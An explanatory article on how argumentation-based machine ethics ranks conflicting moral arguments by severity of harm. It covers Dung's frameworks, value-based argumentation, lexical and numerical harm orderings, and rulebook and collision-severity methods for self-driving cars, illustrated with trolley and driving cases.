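# Using the severity of harm to order conflicting arguments in argumentation-based machine ethics

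## Why conflicting moral arguments need a ranking

Argumentation-based machine ethics is an approach to building computer systems that choose between actions on moral grounds. Such a system constructs arguments for and against each option, works out which arguments conflict, computes which ones it can accept together, and chooses an action based on those. Argumentation is one of several techniques in machine ethics, the wider field concerned with making machines behave ethically. The technique comes from a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information.

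Two arguments can have true premises and follow sensible rules, yet support opposite actions. The logic then gives no reason to prefer either one. The program needs a way to determine which argument is stronger, and one option is to compare the harms on which the arguments are based. If five deaths are worse than one, an argument based on five deaths can outrank an argument based on one.

### Arguments and the ways they conflict

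In this literature, an argument is a chain of premises and rules that ends in a conclusion. Strict rules guarantee their conclusion, as in "if the animal is an emu, it is a bird". Defeasible rules create a presumption that further information can overturn, as in "if the animal is a bird, it flies". Both examples come from *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of the field. Most moral rules seem to be defeasible. For example, "do not take what belongs to someone else" is usually a good guide, but not when the kitchen is on fire and the only extinguisher is the neighbour's.

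When two arguments conflict, researchers say that one attacks the other, and an attack can take three forms. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014), a tutorial on a widely used system for building arguments from rules, illustrates these with a story. Someone believes that John was in Holland Park this morning and concludes that he was in London, since the park is in London. Jan then reports having met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This contradicts a premise of the argument, and an attack on a premise is called undermining. Now suppose the person had inferred that John was in the park from seeing him there while out jogging. Jan's report then contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step, which makes the attack a rebuttal. Finally, suppose John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and Jan is his friend. This is a reason not to infer John's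 location from Jan's report, though it is not evidence of where John was. An attack on a step of inference is called an undercut.

None of this applies to strict steps, because their premises guarantee their conclusions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step has to find fault with a premise.

### Two arguments about a trolley

Trolley problems are by far the most popular examples in machine ethics, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). They go back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who used them to examine the difference between acting and failing to act. In the standard version a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track ahead unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Suppose that a program controls the switch. It can build two arguments:

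- Argument D: if the trolley stays on course, five people will die. Prevent deaths where possible. So divert the trolley.
- Argument N: diverting the trolley will kill one person. Do not kill. So do not divert the trolley.

Both rules are defeasible and the conclusions contradict each other, so D and N rebut each other. Neither argument contains a mistake. The premises are true in the story, and few people would want to reject either rule.

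### Which arguments a program can accept

The standard way of sorting out such conflicts comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung's idea was to ignore what the arguments are about and look only at which ones attack which. An argumentation framework, in his sense, is a set of arguments together with a list of attacks. One can draw it as dots and arrows, and the trolley gives two dots with an arrow in each direction:

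AR = {D, N}, attacks = {(D, N), (N, D)}

A reasonable person would not accept two arguments that attack each other. Dung calls a set of arguments conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. Accepted arguments should also be defended against attack. A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an argument attacks one of its members, some member attacks that argument in return.

With two arguments, there are four sets to check. The set {D, N} is not admissible because its members attack each other. The set {D} is admissible because it is conflict-free and D attacks N in return. The set {N} is admissible for the same reason. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend.

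Dung then gives several rules for selecting acceptable sets of arguments, which he calls extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one, and the trolley framework has two, {D} and {N}.

The grounded extension reflects a more cautious attitude, and each framework has exactly one. To construct it, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. One then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, meaning that they attack all its attackers, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. Formally, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one reaches it by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. In the trolley case, D and N both have attackers, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

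A cautious program therefore accepts neither argument. A bolder one, which accepts any preferred extension, finds two defensible positions that recommend opposite actions, and it could only choose between them at random. Dung discusses a case with the same structure, known as the Nixon diamond: Nixon was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. Suspending judgement about Nixon is harmless, but doing so at the switch has serious consequences, because a program that reaches no verdict leaves the trolley on its course, which is what N recommends.

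### Breaking the tie

Some ties between arguments can be broken without a ranking. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government refuses to recognise his. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The arguments are tied until the first speaker adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which, if true, would justify his own government's refusal. This new argument attacks the reply and is not itself attacked, so the original complaint becomes acceptable again.

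The trolley conflict could be resolved in the same way. Let U be the argument that the figure on the side track is a dummy left by a maintenance crew. U undermines N. The grounded extension now contains U, because nothing attacks it, and D, because U defends it, so the program diverts the trolley without any judgement about how bad deaths are.

Foot's story has no U, though, so the tie remains even when all the facts are known. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2002) regards such ties as common in moral and legal debate. In his example, one person wants to raise income tax for the sake of equality, and another opposes the increase because enterprise deserves a reward. Neither is likely to back down, and each can accept that the other's argument is sound but hold that it matters less.

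If five deaths are judged worse than one, D becomes the stronger argument in the trolley case, because it is based on five deaths and N on one. Roughly speaking, an attack by a weaker argument on a stronger one fails, so N's attack on D fails and D's attack on N stands. Nothing now successfully attacks D, so D enters the grounded extension at the first step. N stays out because no argument defends it. {D} is also the only preferred extension, so the cautious program and the bold one both divert the trolley.

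N, the argument against diverting, is defeated but not refuted. Its premise is still true, and the death on the side track is still a reason not to divert. If the main track were empty, that reason would be enough to decide against diverting.

The moral judgement has to come from outside the framework, because the same steps would give the opposite verdict under a different ranking. A designer who thought it worse to kill one person than to let five die would make N the stronger argument. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) reports that there is no universal consensus on what the trolley operator should do, and that responses may vary by culture.

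What is ranked also matters. Bench-Capon attaches a value to each argument, such as life or property, and lets an argument withstand an attack if its value ranks higher than the attacker's. Ranking values would not help with the trolley, at least on the most natural reading, because D and N both appeal to the value of life. Attacks between arguments that share a value always succeed in his framework, so D and N would stay deadlocked unless the designer divided life into more specific values. He writes that in a deadlock like this "we must choose between two alternatives on no rational grounds". Ranking by severity can separate D from N because severity depends on how much harm is at stake as well as what kind.

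Not every moral conflict needs a ranking. Bench-Capon analyses a case in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. He sets out six arguments, some based on life and others on property. When all six are considered, the argument that Hal must make good what he took survives whether life ranks above property or below it. One of the six is that Hal has put Carla's life in danger. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin, that argument no longer applies, and the answer depends on the ranking.

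### From logic to machine ethics

Dung wanted a general account of how people come to accept arguments, rather than a theory of ethics. He tested it on existing logics for defeasible reasoning, on games with many players and on the problem of matching couples into stable marriages. His paper became the common starting point for the field and had more than 4,000 citations by the time of its 25th-anniversary foreword.

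All attacks in Dung's framework have equal force. Amgoud and Cayrol (1998), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, added preferences, so that an argument preferred to its attacker "defends itself". One of their examples has the same structure as the trolley problem, in which two arguments attack each other and neither is accepted until one is preferred. In their worked examples, arguments from more certain beliefs defeat arguments from less certain ones. Bench-Capon's 2002 paper based the comparison on values instead and allowed different audiences to rank them differently. Atkinson and Wyner point out that this gave some content to preferences that had been entirely abstract. Their 2013 survey lists legal decisions, political debates and moral problems that researchers had modelled in this way.

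The move into machine ethics, from about 2016, was largely a change of purpose. Earlier work had mostly modelled how people argue about what to do, but some researchers now wanted machines that could decide what to do. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, adopts a distinction between implicit and full ethical systems. A cash machine is an implicit ethical system because its design keeps it from paying the wrong person. A full ethical system contains an explicit model of ethics and can justify its judgements when considerations conflict. Verheij offered his formal model of arguments and values as a step towards full ethical systems. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, set a more modest goal, in which the machine need only behave in ways that would count as ethical in a human being, and its designers hold the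 ethical theory.

Later systems differ in where the arguments come from and how conflicts between them are resolved. Jeromela's *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2019) considers a self-driving car in a tunnel when a drunk driver swerves into its lane. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver die; if it turns, it kills a motorcyclist. One argument opposes ever taking an action that kills, and another favours the fewest casualties. They attack each other, and the outcome depends on which of two ethical theories ranks higher. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker et al., 2023), the program generates its own arguments. For every possible outcome of every action, it generates a default argument that the action was acceptable, given that outcome and its probability, and then searches for attacks by asking critical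 questions on behalf of the alternative actions. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), moral theories generate the attacks, and an attack fails if a higher-ranking theory favours the policy under attack.

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) use the strength of reasons to decide between conflicting arguments. They start from contractualism, the view that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of their examples, a car must either run over a pedestrian or turn and get scratched. An earlier method builds a separate framework for each person affected and accepts only the arguments that survive in all of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues warn that this method might support neither action in such a case, although the right choice is obvious. They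 instead put everyone's reasons into one framework and let the weight of each reason determine which attacks succeed.

Explicit rankings also appear outside argumentation. *Formal Raising* (2026) compares actions by the priority of the ethical properties they violate, without using arguments.

### What designers see in it

The main attraction for designers is that the reasons for a decision stay visible. After the trolley decision, an engineer can list D and N, point to the attack that failed, and name the judgement that made it fail. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses argumentation to explain an ethical agent's choices, and *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) uses the same graph of arguments to make decisions and explain them. People can also inspect an explicit ranking before the system runs. *Specifying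 Agent Ethics* mentions a claimed benefit of designs with explicit orderings, which is that stakeholders can "sign off" on them as matching their values.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that Marek Sergot reworked a value-based treatment of a dilemma about diabetics and concluded that the argumentation version does not work well and does not scale. He replaced it with conditional commands that allow for exceptions. The visible reasons also cannot explain everything. An engineer who traces the trolley verdict back to its source finds the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, and the program has no argument for that judgement unless the designer supplied one.

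## What a ranking of harms contains

In the trolley case, a program needs only one judgement of severity, that five deaths are worse than one. A program used in a hospital or on the road will have to compare many combinations of deaths, injuries, damaged property and broken promises, so its designer has to decide what to rank and how much information the ranking should contain.

### Outcomes, harms or principles

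A designer can rank whole outcomes, such as "one person dies and five survive", or single harms, such as a death or a broken leg. The designer can also rank principles, such as "do not endanger life" and "do not lie", and compare actions by the principles they violate.

The program ultimately has to choose between whole outcomes, but there are very many of them. A list of harms or principles is much shorter. However, one outcome can involve several harms, so a designer who ranks harms or principles also needs a rule for comparing combinations.

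*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives such a rule for self-driving cars. A "rulebook" is a set of rules with priorities, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The rule against hitting people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy that human bodies absorb, so slowing down before an unavoidable collision would reduce the violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

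### Total and partial preorders

The mathematical name for a ranking of this kind is a preorder. Write a ≽ b for "a is at least as bad as b". The relation ≽ is a preorder if it meets two conditions:

- Reflexivity: a ≽ a for every a.
- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

If a ≽ b holds but b ≽ a does not, then a is strictly worse than b. If both hold, the two are equally bad. If neither holds, the two are unranked. A total preorder ranks every pair, while a partial preorder may leave some pairs unranked.

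Transitivity matters because it rules out cycles. If A were worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, a program would have no least bad option to choose, because each option would be worse than one of the others.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a driving example of each relation. Avoiding collisions has priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and of animals are not ranked against each other.

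If a ranking of rules has gaps, the resulting ranking of outcomes has gaps too. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle and can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to keep a safe distance. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against distance from obstacles, it does not rank the two manoeuvres either. The planning software needs a complete order, so the developers have to fill the gap. Squeezing past ranks higher if they put lane keeping first, and crossing the boundary ranks higher if they put distance first.

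### Ranks, levels and numbers

The simplest form is an ordinal ranking, which lists harms from worst to least bad and gives no other information. A second form sorts harms into levels with lexical priority, so that any difference at a higher level outweighs all differences below it. A third form gives each harm a number on a single scale, so that harms can add up and many small ones can outweigh a large one.

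The second and third forms can be treated as special cases of one structure, the rulebook. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), weighted scores correspond to a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank, and lexical orders to one whose priorities form a complete order. Equal rank does not determine how much of one violation offsets a given amount of another, so the designer still has to choose the weights.

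### Counting violations from the top

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump rank principles, which they call properties. Each property P_i has a priority π_i, and the program checks whether an action violates it:

v_i(a) = 1 if action a violates P_i, and 0 otherwise

For each priority level Π, the program counts the violations:

V_Π(a) = the sum of v_i(a) over all properties with π_i = Π

It then compares two actions from the highest level down. Let Π* be the highest level at which their counts differ. Action a is preferable to action b exactly when

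V_Π*(a) < V_Π*(b)

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, which has priority 100. Lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. At level 100, telling the truth has one violation and lying has none, so the program lies without considering level 50. The program needs no exception that permits lying to save a life, and it still records the lie as a violation.

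The priorities express only an order. A priority of 100 is not twice as important as one of 50, and replacing them with 3 and 2 would change nothing. Designers can also mark a property as hard. The program rejects any action that violates a hard property if some alternative violates none. If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that its ethical model does not determine which is better.

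The trolley problem would produce such a report. Staying on course and diverting each violate the protection of life once, because the formula counts violated properties, not victims. To separate five deaths from one, a designer would have to add a property such as "avoid multiple deaths". The counts also depend on how the designer divides the properties, so splitting one property into two at the same level can make an action look twice as bad.

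### Utility classes

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* combines levels with numbers. Kolker and colleagues start from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection to putting all outcomes on one numerical scale. A holiday in Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but how much more is unclear, and offering 1,000 or 1,001 apples does not necessarily make the apples more attractive.

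Their solution is to sort utilities into classes. A utility class is a set of triples ⟨s, φ, v⟩, where s is a yes-or-no fact about the world, φ is true or false, and v is a real number, the utility of s having the value φ. The classes come in order of importance, u₁, u₂ and so on. Where i < j:

- every positive utility in u_i is greater than any utility in u_j;
- every negative utility in u_i is less than any utility in u_j.

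In the example, the first class contains ⟨holiday, true, 1⟩ and the second contains ⟨apple, true, 1⟩. Both have the number 1, but the holiday is "immeasurably" better because it is in the first class. To compare two outcomes, the program finds the first class in which their utilities differ. When there is no uncertainty about what will happen, it prefers the outcome with the higher utility in that class.

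Unlike a count of violated properties, this method can handle the trolley problem. The designer represents each death as a separate fact with utility −1, so staying on course scores −5 and diverting scores −1.

With classes, a designer can also avoid choosing an exact utility. In the paper's test case, a university library system can recommend a book to a student by using data about what other students borrowed. The system recommends the book if the student passing a test has a utility of 1 and the others finding out has a utility of −1, but not if the others finding out has a utility of −5. It also doesn't recommend the book if that harm stays at −1 but moves to a higher class. The designer then only has to judge that the harm matters more than the test, although putting it in a higher class implies that it matters immeasurably more, which is a strong claim.

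### Ranking complete cases

Verheij ranks whole outcomes, which he describes as cases. A case model is a pair (C, ≥), where C is a finite set of sentences and ≥ means "at least as preferred as". It has to meet these conditions:

- each case in C is logically consistent;
- no two different cases can be true together;
- ≥ is a total preorder.

An argument's strength depends on the most preferred case that fits both its premises and its conclusion. An argument from premises φ to a conclusion ψ is presumptively valid if, among the cases that fit the premises, one of the most preferred also fits the conclusion. Formally, some case ω in C must imply both φ and ψ, and ω ≥ ω′ must hold for every case ω′ in C that implies φ.

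For the trolley, a designer could write two cases:

- Case 1: runaway trolley, divert, one person dies.
- Case 2: runaway trolley, do not divert, five people die.

If Case 1 ranks higher, the argument from "runaway trolley" to "divert" is presumptively valid and the argument to "do not divert" is not. If the cases rank equally, both arguments are valid, but an argument for doing both is not.

The facts of the situation can change the verdict even if the ranking stays the same. In one of Verheij's driving examples, a risk of collision supports an abrupt stop. If someone is close behind, the only case that fits the facts is one with careful braking, so the conclusion changes.

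Judging an argument by its best case seems risky when an action could turn out in several ways. An argument for speeding could count as strong because nobody gets hurt in one case, unless the ranking also reflects how likely each case is. Writing out the cases also takes work, as Verheij needs ten cases to represent a legal hierarchy with only eight elements.

### The same harms in three forms

To see where the forms differ, suppose a designer ranks three outcomes from worst to least bad: one person dies, ten people suffer serious injuries, and a crash wrecks a car but hurts nobody.

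In the lexical version, the designer ranks deaths above serious injuries and serious injuries above property damage, and counts the victims or wrecked cars at each level. In the numerical version, the designer scores a death at −100, a serious injury at −10 and a wrecked car at −1, and adds up the scores.

| Comparison | Ordinal ranks | Lexical levels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or ten serious injuries | Death is worse | Death is worse | Equally bad |
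| One death or eleven serious injuries | No answer | Death is worse | Injuries are worse |
| One death or 150 wrecked cars | No answer | Death is worse | Cars are worse |
| Ten serious injuries or one wrecked car | Injuries are worse | Injuries are worse | Injuries are worse |

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses the tie in the first row to object to numerical scores. If an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries equal one death, which the paper rejects as counterintuitive. Changing the utility of a death to −1,000 only raises the number of injuries needed to 100. As long as the figures are finite and the harms are added together, some number of injuries will equal a death.

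This objection applies more to adding the numbers than to using them. A program could compare only the worst harm that anyone suffers, and then −100 would always be worse than −10. Lexical levels also avoid the tie, but they make one death worse than a million serious injuries, which many people would also find hard to accept. Any choice of format therefore involves a moral judgment about whether a lesser harm to many people can be as bad as a greater harm to one.

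Utility classes can give either answer, depending on where the designer draws the boundary. If deaths and injuries are in separate classes, the classes behave like lexical levels. If both are in the top class and property is below, one death ties with ten injuries at −100, and the property class breaks the tie. Ten injuries and a wrecked car would then be worse than one death alone.

To rank harms ordinally, a designer only has to judge which of two outcomes is worse, but the ranking covers only the outcomes on the list. Each outcome's description also has to include everything that matters. If it matters that one of the ten injured people is a child, that outcome needs its own entry.

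Lexical levels require sharp boundaries. Someone has to decide where serious injuries begin, and a slight change in an injury can then move it to a level where it outweighs everything below. If harm is measured precisely, the top level will also decide almost every case, because two manoeuvres rarely transfer exactly the same energy to a pedestrian. Wongpiromsarn deals with this by setting thresholds and treating all risks below them as equally acceptable, which lets lower priorities have some influence.

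Ranking harms with numbers requires the strongest assumptions. Every harm has to fit on one scale, and the difference between two scores has to reflect how much worse one harm is than the other. A single scale also ranks every pair of harms, even when neither seems worse and they don't seem equally bad.

### Grading the severity of a collision

Researchers working on automated vehicles have tried to base such numbers on accident data. In medicine, the Abbreviated Injury Scale grades an injury from 0 to 6. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if it causes at least one injury of grade 3 or higher. The grades are ordinal, but the Injury Severity Score is calculated as if they were quantities, by squaring the grades of the three worst-injured body regions and adding the squares. Three grade-3 injuries in different regions therefore score 27, slightly more than the 25 for a single grade-5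 injury.

Designers cannot know these grades before a crash, so they estimate them from speed. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) uses the change in velocity during the collision. It takes thresholds for severe harm from earlier studies, typically the change in velocity at which the probability of a serious injury reaches 10%. These are about 25 km/h for hitting a pedestrian, 28 km/h for a frontal collision between vehicles and 38 km/h for a rear collision. The side-impact threshold is 20 km/h on the driver's side and 23 km/h on the passenger's side.

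The harm to a road user is then

h = c × |v_f − v_i|

where v_i and v_f are the person's velocities before and after impact, and c represents physical vulnerability. In the worked example, c = 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a serious injury. A probability of 10% multiplies the change in velocity by about 1.1, and a probability of 50% doubles it.

The thresholds for vehicle occupants come from data on belted people aged 16 to 55 in front seats, so they may not hold for a child in the back. The formula also leaves out damage to objects, so a crash into a wall counts only as harm to the people in the car.

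In Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory, each road user has a claim not to suffer harm, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Road users also have a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them, so the right choice is not simply the one with the lowest total harm. One illustration has six ranks, with young pedestrians at the top and adult passengers at the bottom. Valence ranks people, not harms, and Evans and colleagues note that a German ethics commission forbids distinctions by age.

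A "moral profile" determines how valences and harms combine. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless its passengers face severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces severe risk.

The paper tests both profiles on a car that must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 54 km/h, all three collisions exceed the thresholds. The altruistic car switches to protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, which gives the passengers a harm score of zero. The egoistic car hits the wall, which gives its passengers a score of 15.8. At 27 km/h, the collisions with the pedestrian and the wall fall below the thresholds, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

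The harm scores were the same for both profiles, so measuring severity did not settle which outcome was worse. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) applies three other rules to scores of this kind. A utilitarian rule minimises total harm, an egalitarian rule also penalises uneven harm, and a contractarian rule starts from the most equal option and reduces the largest harm if nobody else becomes worse off. If one manoeuvre gives two people harms of 6 each and another gives them 10 and 0, the second has the lower total but the first is more equal. None of the three rules counts the passengers in each vehicle, so a full car and a car with only a driver get the same weight.

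*Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) derives severity scores from US fatality statistics. Types of crash that caused more deaths in total get higher scores, so a common type can outscore a rarer but deadlier one. Hitting a pedestrian and hitting another car at an angle both score 0.17. The system then adds a priority score for what the car would hit: 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects.

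Millan Blanquel also tries multiplying the two scores instead of adding them, which can reverse a ranking. Sideswiping another vehicle has a severity of 0.027, and hitting an animal has a severity of 0.05. Adding the priority scores gives 0.327 for the vehicle and 0.25 for the animal, so the car should hit the animal. Multiplying gives 0.0081 and 0.01, so the car should sideswipe the vehicle. Millan Blanquel acknowledges that there is no established method for this calculation and that such a number may not be enough to justify an ethical decision.

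## From ranked harms to ranked arguments

A ranking of harms compares outcomes, such as a death and a wrecked car, but conflicts arise between arguments, which also contain facts, predictions and rules. A designer therefore has to decide which part of an argument to assign the harm to, and how that part determines the strength of the whole argument.

### Where the harm enters an argument

Much of the research on this question uses a template for arguments about what to do, known as the practical-reasoning scheme. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, developed it from an earlier scheme by the philosopher Douglas Walton. It has five parts:

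- R, the present circumstances;
- A, an action;
- S, the new circumstances that A would bring about;
- G, a goal, meaning the part of S that someone wants;
- V, the value that achieving G would promote.

Such an argument supports action A because, in circumstances R, A leads to state S, achieves goal G and promotes value V. In argument D from the trolley problem, the trolley is heading for five people (R) and the action is to divert it (A). Diverting it leaves five people alive and one dead (S), achieves the goal of keeping the five alive (G) and promotes the value of life (V).

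Walton's scheme had only an action and a goal. Atkinson and colleagues split the goal into three parts because people can have different reasons for the same action. In their example, a traveller in Liverpool takes a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. If the aim is to be in London, the only alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If the aim is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow Airport instead. If the aim is to honour the friendship, a phone call might do.

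The scheme also has a negative form, which *States, goals and values* describes as justifying actions that avoid demoting a value. Argument N, against diverting the trolley, has this form. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen "critical questions" that can challenge an argument from the scheme. Some concern whether the circumstances are as described, or whether another action would promote the same value. Another is whether the action has a side effect that demotes the value it is supposed to promote. Diverting the trolley does, because it saves lives but also takes one.

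Harm enters in the step from S to V. In the formal version, this step has only three possible labels: + if the action promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither. A plus sign for life could therefore mean one life saved or five. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016) leave the question of how much an action promotes or demotes a value to future work. To rank arguments by severity, a designer has to add this information, for example by replacing "demotes life" with "five people die".

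Describing the effects of an action also takes judgement. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the fable in which a grasshopper plays all summer and begs an ant for food in winter. On one description, the ant chooses between its pleasure and the grasshopper's life, and they suggest that no morally acceptable ranking puts the pleasure first. On another description, refusing promotes justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. A ranking of harms would include the grasshopper's death either way but have no obvious place for the justice of the refusal.

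### Harm averted and harm caused

An action can avert one harm and cause another. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) represents these effects separately, with a supporting argument for each value that a plan promotes and a blocking argument for each value it demotes. With only two options, a program can compare the two kinds of argument directly. Diverting the trolley averts the five deaths that would result from staying on course, so comparing the harm that diverting averts with the harm it causes amounts to comparing the two outcomes.

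With three options, the two measures can give different results. Suppose five people are on the main track and the switch has three positions. Going straight kills all five. The left track avoids them but has three other people on it. The right track has one other person on it and bypasses four of the five, but it rejoins the main track before the fifth, who also dies.

| Option | Deaths averted | Deaths caused | Total deaths |
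|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Left | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If an argument's strength depends on the harm averted, the argument for going left is the strongest, so it outranks both the argument for going right and the objection that three people will die on the left track. The program then goes left and three people die, although going right would have killed two. If the program instead minimises the harm it causes, it goes straight on and five people die. It goes right only if it minimises the total harm.

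The figures for harm averted and caused also depend on the baseline, which is going straight on in the table. If the baseline is going left, going right averts three deaths and causes two. A designer can avoid choosing a baseline by building an argument for each option over each other option, and ranking each argument by the total harm under the option it opposes. The argument for going right instead of left then has a strength of three deaths, and the opposite argument has a strength of two. The argument for going right instead of straight on also outranks its opposite, by five deaths to two. These comparisons cannot form a cycle as long as the ranking of outcomes is transitive.

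Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will want to keep the two columns separate, but they need a reason other than severity for that view.

The harm that proposals cause can also break a tie between them. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, a government wants to reduce road deaths and can either install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. If life ranks above both privacy and the budget, neither objection can defeat the proposal it attacks, and both proposals save lives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education if the money is available, because the privacy objection to cameras still stands.

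### Last-link and weakest-link

In ASPIC+, the system for building arguments from premises and rules, priorities belong to individual premises and defeasible rules. The simplest way to carry over a harm ordering is to give each harm to the rule that draws a moral conclusion from it. If h(r) is the harm in rule r, then

r < r′ exactly when h(r′) is strictly worse than h(r)

where r < r′ means that r has lower priority. The rule has to mention the particular harm, so argument D needs a rule such as "if five people will die, divert" instead of "prevent deaths where possible". Gaps carry over as well: if the ordering doesn't rank two harms, it doesn't rank the corresponding rules.

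But most arguments contain more than one rule. A car that detects a pedestrian needs one rule to infer from the sensor's signal that a person is present and another to infer what action to take. There are two standard ways to compare such arguments.

The last-link principle compares arguments by their last defeasible rules. If an argument's final step is defeasible, only that rule counts. If the final step is strict, the last defeasible rule on each branch leading to it counts, so there may be several. If neither argument has any defeasible rules, the comparison uses their uncertain premises.

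The weakest-link principle compares arguments on all their uncertain elements. If the only uncertain elements are rules, it compares all the defeasible rules in one argument with all those in the other. If the only uncertain elements are premises, it compares the premises. Otherwise, an argument is weaker only if both its premises and its rules are weaker.

Both principles can require a comparison between sets of rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines two ways to do this. For non-empty sets Γ and Δ:

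- Elitist: Γ is weaker than Δ if some rule in Γ ranks below every rule in Δ, or ∃x ∈ Γ ∀y ∈ Δ: x < y.
- Democratic: Γ is weaker than Δ if every rule in Γ ranks below some rule in Δ, or ∀x ∈ Γ ∃y ∈ Δ: x < y.

An empty set is never weaker than another set, and every non-empty set is weaker than an empty one, because an argument with no uncertain rules is considered as strong as its rules can make it. The strict sign < also matters. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) found that an earlier published version of the elitist comparison does not guarantee rational results, and recommended a strict version instead.

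Roughly, the elitist comparison depends on each argument's lowest-ranked rule, and the democratic comparison depends on its highest-ranked rule. Suppose one argument uses rules with ranks 1 and 5 and another uses rules with ranks 3 and 4, where a higher number means a higher priority. Under the elitist comparison, the first argument is weaker because 1 is below both 3 and 4. Under the democratic comparison, the second is weaker because 3 and 4 are both below 5.

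Oddly, adding premises can make an argument stronger under the democratic comparison. Suppose premise p ranks below premise r, and premise q is unranked relative to both. An argument from p alone is weaker than an argument from r, but an argument from p and q together is not. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* proves that this cannot happen with the elitist comparison.

Something similar happens in a murder case that Pisano, Calegari and colleagues (2021) use to test their software in *A Mechanism for Reasoning over Defeasible Preferences in Arg2P*. One of three suspects is guilty, and the third is known to be innocent. The first has a motive and the second does not, so the presumption that the second is innocent outranks the presumption that the first is. With an ordering based on last rules, the program clears the second suspect and convicts the first. With the democratic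 weakest-link ordering, it can no longer clear the second suspect, because one argument against this suspect also relies on a presumption that the third is innocent, and no preference ranks that presumption below anything. This presumption changes the result even though it is redundant, since the third suspect's innocence is already an established fact.

### An unreliable sensor

Suppose that a self-driving car has a sensor that often reports pedestrians who are not there. It now reports one. The car could swerve, but there is a barrier beside the lane, so swerving will certainly damage the car. The program has three defeasible rules:

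- d₁: if the sensor reports a pedestrian, there is a pedestrian ahead.
- d₂: if there is a pedestrian ahead, swerve to prevent a death.
- d₃: if swerving will damage the car, do not swerve.

The argument for swerving uses d₁ and d₂, and the argument against it uses only d₃. Neither has an uncertain premise, because the sensor has certainly made a report and swerving will certainly damage the car. A death is worse than a damaged car, so d₂ ranks above d₃. Suppose that the designer also ranks d₁ below d₃ because of the sensor's poor record:

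d₁ < d₃ < d₂

Under last-link, the program compares d₂ with d₃ and swerves. Under weakest-link, it compares {d₁, d₂} with {d₃}. On the elitist comparison, the argument for swerving is weaker because d₁ ranks below d₃, so the car stays in its lane. On the democratic comparison, the argument against swerving is weaker because d₃ ranks below d₂, so the car swerves.

The weak point is ranking d₁ below d₃. The rank of d₁ reflects how often the sensor is right, while the rank of d₃ reflects how bad it is to damage a car. Putting them in order implies that the sensor is less reliable than the damage is bad, and it is hard to say what that means. The two could be related by weighing each harm by its probability, but neither principle does this.

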